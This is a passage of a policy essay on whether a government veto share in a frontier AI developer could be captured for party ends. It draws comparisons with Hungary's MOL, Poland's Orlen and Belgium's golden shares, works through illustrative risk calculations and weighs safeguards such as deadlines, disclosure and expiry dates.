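**Governments in Hungary, Poland and Turkey have used such rights for party ends.** The United States, however, has federal judges who serve for life, a much deeper stock market and shareholders who readily sue. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the government's stake in Intel already argue that the president cannot make the state a part-owner of a listed company without Congress, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

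These are real differences from Hungary, where the governing party could rewrite the constitution. Poland is a closer comparison because it had private shareholders, EU law and an opposition strong enough to win the next election. Even so, Orlen bought 20 regional newspapers. Investors sold Orlen and KGHM shares when ministers dismissed the companies' chief executives, but the dismissals continued.

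Some evidence also comes from the United States. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed other technology companies to consider Intel's chips after the government became Intel's largest shareholder.

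An American government has evidently been willing to use its position as a shareholder to change commercial decisions, though neither case shows a party using a company to win an election. A president can openly defend saving a steel plant, and taxpayers benefit if Intel finds customers.

Personal financial interests are another danger. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares months after the government's investment had raised their price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

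The claim that **a veto is enough** is the weakest of the four. A veto does not let the state appoint a board, and most of what ruling parties did with companies in Poland and Turkey needed managers or bankers who would act for them.

R Street argues that governments with golden shares consistently intervene, but its historical examples involve ordinary shareholdings. France, for instance, spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, so that it could defeat a resolution on voting rights. This shows what a government can do with almost a fifth of a company's shares, a much larger stake than a veto share would give it.

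How much a government could gain from a veto depends on what the veto covers. MOL needs the consent of the holder of its "B" share only for certain decisions of its shareholders' meeting. An AI developer may want to release new models several times a year, and its revenue depends on them. If every release needed the government's consent, the company would always have a request pending or coming up, so it would always have a reason to keep the government happy.

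A veto over changes of control could even help a government choose the board indirectly. The government could refuse every buyer except a friendly one, which would appoint the directors once it owned the company. Law and Justice's warning to bidders for EDF's Polish power stations shows how this might begin. The tactic would work only if the existing owners wanted to sell.

**Control over AI would be worth a party's effort.** People increasingly use AI models to form opinions and make decisions, so R Street argues that government influence over them would be more dangerous than influence over steel or cars. A party that affected how a popular model answered questions about immigration or the economy could reach more voters than Orlen did with its regional newspapers.

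However, a US president has little need for a veto share, because the government already has similar power over AI developers without owning any shares. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, then its newest model, because the Trump administration asked it to. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5, after the government ordered it to keep the technology from foreign nationals. The government lifted those restrictions on 30 June, CTV News reports.

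The objection that the share would give a bad president little extra power is strong. But if it is right, the share would also add little protection under a good president, which weakens the case for creating the veto.

The share would add a lasting power that does not have to meet legal tests. Trump's executive order of 2 June only asks developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review, so they can decline, and any later president can revoke the order. A binding order needs a basis in law, which a court can examine. A veto in the company's articles could bind the company without any finding of danger, and would last until a government gave it up.

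A veto over a single developer might also be worth less than it seems, because users who distrusted a government-influenced model could switch to another. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the leading models perform similarly and that free ones are only a few months behind. Switching would be harder if every leading American developer had given the government the same veto, and Altman already wants them all to give it the same stake.

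### One veto under three governments

Suppose a government persuades a frontier developer to give it one special share. The company's articles then require the government's consent before the company releases a new flagship model or anyone acquires more than half of the company's votes. The government does not have to give reasons or decide by a deadline.

The next president might belong to another party and consider the company an enemy. When the company asks for permission to release a model, officials could say they need more time and hint at what the company could do to get approval.

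The bargaining formula for MOL and the Polish vetoes applies here too. Suppose the release is worth *V* = $3 billion to the company, a delay while it goes to court would cost *D* = $1 billion, and a court would uphold the refusal with probability *p* = 0.2. By refusing to bargain, the company would expect to lose

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*D* = $0.6 billion + $0.8 billion = $1.4 billion.

It would therefore be willing to give up favours worth almost that much.

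Even if the company were certain to win in court, it would lose $1 billion waiting for the ruling. Faster courts would help more. If the court ruled within weeks, the delay would cost only $0.1 billion and the total would fall to $0.68 billion. Delay is especially expensive in this industry because, as Schneier and Sanders note, a frontier model loses its value within months.

The company could also do the party favours at almost no expense to itself. It might soften its model's answers about the president's record, give a friendly firm early access or drop its objections to a surveillance contract. These favours would help the party a lot, and most of the harm would fall on the model's users.

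Such a favour would be harder to notice than the dismissal of newspaper editors, because it might change only some of the model's answers. Researchers could still detect it by putting the same political questions to successive versions of the model, and employees could tell journalists. The company might also refuse and publicise the demand, especially if customers would punish it for giving in.

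If the owners wanted to sell, the president could block every serious bidder until a political ally made an offer. The ally might buy the company cheaply, because other bidders would expect a refusal. Such a sale would do more lasting damage than a blocked release, because the next government would hold the veto but could not use it to remove an owner its predecessor had approved.

If the new president is close to the company's leaders and never objects to anything, the company could release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, and the government would consent without looking closely.

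Similarly, when Orlen sold part of the Gdańsk refinery, the Polish minister who could have objected supported the deal. A passive stake would add a financial reason to consent. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and blocking a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. Axios also points out that, under OpenAI's offer, the government would have money at stake when it decided whether to limit a release.

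In this case, the veto does harm by changing what other people do. The company would have released the model even without a veto, but with one in place, Congress might not bother to pass a law on safety testing, and customers might take the government's consent as proof that somebody had checked the model.

A later government cannot always repair the mistake either. It could press the company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, stresses that no one can then withdraw the model.

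**An outgoing government.** A president who loses an election in November stays in office until 20 January. In those eleven weeks, the government could do several things with the veto:

- consent in advance to all the company's future releases
- approve a sale of the company to an ally
- cancel the share, for a small payment or none
- transfer the share to a private foundation with trustees it trusts

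Cancelling the share would be very hard to undo, because the company would have no reason to agree to a new one. An outgoing government might cancel it to protect the public, because it sincerely feared what its successor would do with the veto, or corruptly, as a favour to the company's owners. Outsiders would struggle to tell these motives apart.

Transferring the share to the defeated party's supporters would be worse, because they could keep blocking releases while the party was out of office. Fidesz similarly transferred the state's ordinary MOL shares to foundations, though it left the "B" share where Magyar's government could inherit it. An American president would find a transfer harder to arrange, since the constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. But if Congress had approved the transfer, a later Congress that took the share back might have to pay for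 it.

### An illustration: five elections at 10%

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each election carries a 10% chance of giving the veto to someone who would misuse it, and that the elections are independent of each other. The chance that all five of the next elections produce an acceptable holder is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, so the chance of at least one bad holder is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

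For American presidential elections, that covers 20 years. The chance is 19% with two elections and 65% with ten. A risk that seems tolerable to the government creating the veto therefore becomes substantial if the veto lasts for decades.

The risk of a bad veto holder could grow if other countries also obtained vetoes. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a US government stake might lead other governments to demand similar arrangements in return for access to their markets. Suppose two countries each held a veto over the same company's releases, and each held five elections. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a bad holder, the chance of getting at least one across all ten would be about 65%.

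The 10% is invented, and the sum leaves out a good deal. To begin with, elections in the same country are not independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the country's politics are healthy, with a 2% risk at each election, and a 20% chance that they are in serious trouble, with a 42% risk. The average risk per election is still 10%. But the chance of at least one bad holder in five elections falls to

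0.8 × (1 − 0.98⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.58⁵) ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Bad holders of the veto are now concentrated in the troubled country, where they are likely to succeed one another in office and where courts and newspapers are least able to restrain them. Misuse is less likely, but it would probably be worse.

The sum also doesn't measure how much harm a bad holder would do with the veto. The same 41% applies to the tax office, the prosecutors and the army, and nobody concludes from it that a country should abolish them. A president willing to misuse the veto would probably misuse those as well. Such a president could also use the kinds of orders and requests that the US government used in June 2026, so only the harm that the veto adds to these existing powers counts against it.

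Above all, the calculation ignores the harm that a well-used veto prevents. Suppose a good holder has a 2% chance in each term of stopping a dangerous release that nothing else would have stopped, while a bad holder always misuses the veto. If *B* is the harm that a good holder prevents and *M* is the harm that a bad holder does, the veto is worth having on average when

0.9 × 0.02 × *B* > 0.1 × *M*,

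which means that *B* must be more than about 5.6 times *M*.

That condition may seem easy to meet to someone who thinks a frontier model could help cause a pandemic, but it will not to someone who expects released models to do limited damage and a captured AI company to help a party stay in power for many years. Most of the disagreement about the veto is over the size of these two harms, and the history of Orlen or MOL gives a rough idea of only the second. The condition also leaves out the harm done by honest mistakes, such as a cautious government delaying a model that would have helped doctors.

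### Leaders whom nobody elected

Elections can remove a bad government as well as install one. If each election has a 10% chance of giving the veto to a bad government, such governments will hold it about 10% of the time on average, although the chance of this happening at least once in five elections is 41%. Voters removed Law and Justice after eight years and Fidesz after 16. The next Polish government took back control of Orlen, and the next Hungarian government recovered much of what Fidesz had put into foundations.

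Company leaders can outlast governments, as Zsolt Hernádi has at MOL. The public cannot vote out the head of an AI company, so a leader with bad judgement may stay indefinitely unless the shareholders are able and willing to dismiss him or her.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders argues that without his bill, a handful of billionaires will decide the future of AI with no democratic input. He told Roll Call that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", and that Altman's plan does not go far enough. The two men met privately in June. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was not enthusiastic about his plan.

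The developers' history gives some support to Sanders's view. Schneier and Sanders recall that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, said they could be trusted to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, and argue that market incentives then changed both companies. Axios quotes Altman as writing in July that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

Changes of party are less of a safeguard if a government can use the veto to win elections. A government that got an AI company to favour it in millions of conversations might make its defeat less likely, and the risk at each election would no longer be a fixed 10%. State banks and friendly newspapers gave the ruling parties of Hungary, Poland and Turkey this kind of advantage, and an AI model might provide a bigger one.

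The democratic argument makes a persuasive case for some public power to stop a dangerous release, but it does not establish that the government should hold that power as a shareholder. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares the plans that Anthropic and OpenAI published in June. Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. OpenAI's plan would also have an evaluator examine models, but the evaluator could not stop a release.

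A future president would inherit Anthropic's proposed testing system as surely as a veto share, and could appoint partisan officials to run it. But if those officials refused a model that had passed a published test, the developer could use the result to show a court that the refusal was improper. It would have much less evidence if the government held a share that let it refuse without giving reasons.

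## Rules that could keep a veto share out of party hands

Donald Tusk's ministers took nine months to replace almost all the state company managers they wanted to remove. After nearly three years in office, they have not reformed the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates Polish judges. They could remove the managers through shareholder votes, but reforming the council takes a new law signed by the president, who vetoed a bill to make the council more independent (European Commission, 2026).

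A government that creates a veto share has to decide how easily later governments can replace whoever exercises the veto. If they can do so easily, a bad government can too, but if they can't, a good government may be stuck with a bad one's appointee. Narrow grounds for a veto, deadlines, publication and expiry dates mostly avoid this conflict because they limit every holder alike. Open competitions also avoid it as long as the winner remains easy to dismiss, but protected terms, independent holders and supermajority locks do not.

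### Why Belgium's veto survived in court

On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled on special powers that Portugal, France and Belgium had kept over privatized companies. EU law lets a government restrict cross-border investment for reasons such as public security, but only as far as necessary. The court rejected the Portuguese and French powers and upheld the Belgian ones.

Portugal capped the stakes that investors from other EU countries could hold in certain companies, and required the finance minister's approval for stakes above 10%. The European Court of Justice found the cap discriminatory and held that economic grounds, such as the state's financial interests, can never justify an approval rule. France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine required investors to get the minister's approval before going above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes (Mondaq,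 2002). The court accepted that France could protect its oil supplies, but the rules did not specify when the minister would refuse.

Belgium had golden shares in two energy companies, the pipeline operator SNTC and the gas company Distrigaz. They gave the government no right to oppose a purchase of the companies' shares, as Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *EU Corporate Law Developments Newsletter* (2002) points out. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) sets out what the government could do instead:

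- The companies had to notify the energy minister before they sold, pledged or changed the use of pipelines and other strategic assets. The minister had 21 days to object.
- Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. They had four working days to ask the minister to annul a decision that they thought contrary to energy policy. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

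The court upheld these powers because the companies needed no prior approval and the minister had to act within strict time limits. The powers covered only strategic assets and specific decisions about them, and the minister could intervene only if energy policy was under threat. He also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

The Belgian decrees were vaguer than this suggests. They let the minister object if he considered that a sale harmed "the national interest in the energy sector", which is not obviously narrower than the French rules. The court relied on the Belgian government's statements that the minister had to give reasons and that his decisions were open to judicial review. The European Commission had not contradicted those statements. A government that copied only the decrees could therefore leave out some of the safeguards that made them acceptable. The rules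 were also untested, since Belgium said in 1998 that it had never used them.

The Commission had argued that a right to object cannot guarantee gas supplies, and that Belgium should have relied on long-term planning, licences or precise standards. The court replied that planning and licences might not let Belgium react quickly, and that precise standards might restrict companies more than a veto limited to specific situations. Similarly, a veto over AI developers cannot make them build safe models, but it might stop a danger that no published standard had anticipated.

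A narrow veto over an AI developer might cover only models that had failed a published test, such as one that checks whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The government would have 21 days to object in writing, and silence would count as consent. Belgium's rules allowed a pipeline sale to proceed after the government was notified, but an AI developer would have to wait out the 21 days before releasing a model, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Judges would also need a deadline, since most of the $1.4 billion loss in the earlier example came from waiting for a court.

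Court review fails if the governing party controls the judges. Law and Justice moved against the Constitutional Tribunal five years before Orlen agreed to buy newspapers, so a party that wants to misuse a veto may well have taken control of the courts first. Review also only helps against refusals, because a developer that gets consent has no reason to sue, even if the government was careless in giving it.

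A government could put the same limits in a statute without owning a share. *Zamiast własności państwowej w gospodarce* (2024), an analysis by the Polish think tank Civil Development Forum (FOR), argues that Poland has had such tools for about two decades. They include investment controls, a statutory veto and sector regulation, which apply to companies regardless of who owns them. A statute covering every frontier developer would make it harder for a president to single out one company.

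### Publishing consents as well as refusals

Publishing consents could expose careless ones that no court would ever examine. Hungary moved towards this kind of openness in July 2026, with a law on its state development bank, MFB. The government can guarantee the bank's obligations by resolution, and CMS's *Hungary passes law strengthening Hungarian Development Bank’s transparency and EU fund management* reports that these resolutions must now be public. The previous law allowed the government to keep them secret.

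In Poland, a bill before parliament would make the government report every year on each state company, including why the state keeps its shares. More than 20 civil society organisations backed it in December 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita (2026). They pointed out that the OECD recommends a transparent ownership policy to countries including Poland. Ministers might struggle to explain some of the shareholdings. *Odpolitycznienie przedsiębiorstw* (Zieliński, 2023) counts 138 companies under the state assets minister's supervision, only 22 of which were on the prime minister's list of firms important to the economy.

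In *Politycy osiedli państwowe firmy. Obowiązkowy raport i jawność utrudni upartyjnienie* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026), two economists from FOR argue that such reports will not end party appointments but will make them harder. Disclosure seems likely to do much the same for a veto, making misuse harder without ending it. A public register could list each request for consent, the date it arrived, the decision, the reasons and the test results. The date matters because an official who wants a favour may delay the decision. Some test results could help people build weapons, so a court or a congressional committee would have to review those in private. The register would still not capture informal pressure, such as a phone call in which an official hints at what might speed up a decision.

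### Expiry dates and voting caps

An expiry date gives later politicians a chance to drop a power, but they may prefer to keep it. In 2020, under Law and Justice, Poland introduced controls on takeovers of Polish companies by investors from outside the EU. They were due to lapse on 24 July 2025. By then Tusk's coalition had a majority in the lower house, which voted 240 to 14, with 183 abstentions, to make the controls permanent, TVP Info reports. The controls may have deserved to continue, but the expiry date did not lead the new government to give up a power its rival had created.

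A veto over an AI developer could expire six months after each presidential inauguration unless Congress renewed it, so a new president would have to win a vote to keep it. If the veto lasted for only one election, the risk in the earlier illustration would be 10% instead of 41%. But a party that controlled Congress and the presidency could renew the veto easily. And if Congress let it lapse, the public would lose whatever protection it gave against dangerous models.

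A voting cap that binds the state, like MOL's, would stop a government with a veto share from adding ordinary shares until it could also choose the board, but it would not restrict the veto itself. If the US government took a veto along with the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered, the company's articles could make that stake passive. The articles would also have to treat all public funds and state-created foundations as one shareholder, or a government could split its shares among several holders, as Fidesz did at MOL.

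The cap also limits good governments. With 10% of the votes, Péter Magyar's ministers cannot dismiss MOL's chief executive. This matters less at an AI developer if no government chose its managers.

### Protecting the person who decides

Hungary's development bank law also makes the bank's leaders harder to dismiss. The minister still appoints the supervisory board and the five to nine directors, who serve five-year terms renewable once. But the minister can now dismiss members of either board only on grounds listed in the law, and needs a written proposal from the supervisory board to dismiss a director. Professional lobbyists and people with political or government posts cannot sit on either board until six months after they leave that work. According to CMS, this ban does not cover ordinary party members.

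The minister appoints both boards, so an outgoing government can leave behind directors whom only its other appointees can propose to dismiss. Directors appointed in 2026 could serve until 2031, a year after the next regular election. If Fidesz had passed the same law in 2025, Magyar would have inherited its directors with the same protection.

Parliament can cut short a term fixed by law by amending that law. That same summer, Tisza ended the terms of the Media Council's members.

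A similar law could give an AI veto to an official whom the president could dismiss only for listed reasons, though the US Supreme Court has limited such protections since 2020. Suppose one government in ten is bad, elections are independent of each other, and good governments choose good officials while bad ones choose bad officials. With this protection, each government would have to work with its predecessor's official instead of installing its own.

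| Government and veto holder | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 90% | 81% |
| Good government, bad holder | 0% | 9% |
| Bad government, good holder | 0% | 9% |
| Both bad | 10% | 1% |

Bad officials hold the veto 10% of the time with or without protection. Protection makes them much less likely to serve alongside a bad government, but it gives each good government a 10% chance of inheriting a hostile official (9 of every 90 good governments). Protection is worthwhile if a bad official does far less harm without a friendly president, prosecutors and tax office. It helps much less against a party that keeps winning. Fidesz governed for four terms, so it would have chosen the official from the second term on.

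### Poland's bills against party appointees

Rules about who may be appointed can limit a bad government's choices without making anyone hard to remove. Poland 2050, a centrist party in Tusk's coalition, has tried to introduce such rules for supervisory boards. WBJ's *Proposal to Depoliticize State-Owned Companies Rejected* describes a plan under which a new Good Governance Committee, rather than the minister, would appoint 30% of the members. A parliamentary committee rejected the plan. The party's original bill had waited more than ten months before the economy committee debated it in January 2025, according to *Ocena projektu ustawy o zarządzaniu spółkami Skarbu Państwa* (2025), an assessment by the business association BCC.

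Poland 2050 introduced another bill that March. Its text, Sejm's *o zmianie ustawy o zasadach zarządzania mieniem państwowym oraz niektórych innych ustaw* (2025), covers companies where the state can appoint at least 70% of the supervisory board. Above that 70%, the state could appoint only independent members chosen through open competitions. In the previous two years, these members must not have belonged to a party, held elected office, or worked for a party or a member of parliament. The bill would also require board members' pay to be published and ban them from donating to parties. The ban would end donations like those Orlen managers reportedly made to Law and Justice.

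In October 2025 Robert Kropiwnicki, then deputy state assets minister, called Poland 2050's proposal "off the rails", XYZ reports. He argued that the government would lose control of state companies. The March bill does not justify that fear, because the minister could still choose 70% of a state-appointed board without a competition. On a ten-member board that is seven members, more than the two thirds needed to dismiss Orlen's chief executive. The bill rounds the 70% up, so the minister could choose four members of a five-member board and all of a three-member one.

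A better objection is that the bill would change too little. The Polish treasury directly appoints only one member of Orlen's supervisory board, so a minister could argue that the bill does not cover Orlen. The bill's explanation refers more loosely to influence over the choice of members, so its sponsors may have meant to include such companies. The government would also make the final choice from a shortlist, after a check by the existing vetting council, and ministers choose that council's members.

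The bill would also accept someone who stood for parliament on a party's list, lost and never joined the party, which could be a large gap. Rzeczpospolita's *68. konkret przedwyborczy Donalda Tuska zamienił się w desant na spółki* (November 2026) identified at least 219 board members with links to the governing parties, mainly by checking who had stood for election on their lists. Of these, 117 had links to the Polish People's Party or to Poland 2050 itself. The newspaper found that companies had held competitions but that party connections still counted.

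The government was still preparing its opinion on Poland 2050's proposal in January 2026, and the bill has apparently not become law. The ministry has since published a rival draft, which would require seven years of professional experience instead of five and accept fewer MBA degrees. Experts quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Eksperci o odpolitycznianiu spółek Skarbu Państwa. Rządowy projekt niewiele zmieni* (2026) said the draft would not stop parties from filling the boards. The ministry replied that it would keep out people without the right skills and would also cover subsidiaries.

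Parties have got round such requirements before. Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec łatwej ścieżki do rad nadzorczych spółek Skarbu Państwa* (2026) reports that politicians changed the law so that an MBA could replace a difficult state exam. Many of them then got their MBAs very quickly from one university, Collegium Humanum.

For an AI veto, a panel outside the government could run the competition, and the ban could extend to former election candidates and party donors. The government could still dismiss the official chosen, which is useful if the official is bad but also lets a bad government remove a good one. At PKP Cargo, the chief executive won an open competition and lost the job within a year.

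### A holder outside the government

The trustees of Hungary's foundations were outside the government, but Fidesz had chosen them and a two-thirds majority requirement protected them. Moving a veto out of a ministry can therefore leave it in the same party's hands.

Tisza's media law is a better example to follow, since the government side names only three of the nine members of the body that oversees public media. If a similar body needed five votes to block an AI model, the governing party would have to persuade at least two members from outside its group. A good government with strong evidence would need those two votes as well, and opposition members might refuse just to embarrass it. If a deadlock counted as consent, the developer could then release a dangerous model.

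The OECD's non-binding guidelines on state-owned enterprises recommend separating the state's role as owner from its role as regulator. A veto share in an AI developer combines these roles. At a minimum, a public fund that earns dividends from the developer should not decide whether to block the developer's models, because the fund would lose money by blocking them.

A supermajority lock does less harm if it protects the limits on a veto instead of the people who hold it. Belgium's government could transfer its golden shares only if a law had first authorised it, which would have made it hard for an outgoing minister to give them to a friendly foundation. An AI developer's articles could require both the government's consent and three quarters of shareholders' votes to widen the veto, but let Congress narrow or cancel it by a simple majority.

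In Poland, by contrast, a government would have to change the law before it could give up control of any of the largest state companies. According to 4liberty.eu, the law bans their privatization and allows the state to transfer their shares only to other state companies.

Strong legal protections can also tempt a well-meaning government to bypass them. Wójcik (2025), in *Poland's Rule-of-Law Repair*, finds that Tusk's coalition made limited progress in its first two years. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) describes how the government, unable to pass key laws, sometimes resorted to measures short of legislation, such as using its rights as owner to replace the heads of state media companies. A president facing a hostile veto holder at an AI company might similarly turn to government contracts or security orders. Even if the president's aim was good, a later government could use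 the same methods to benefit its own party.
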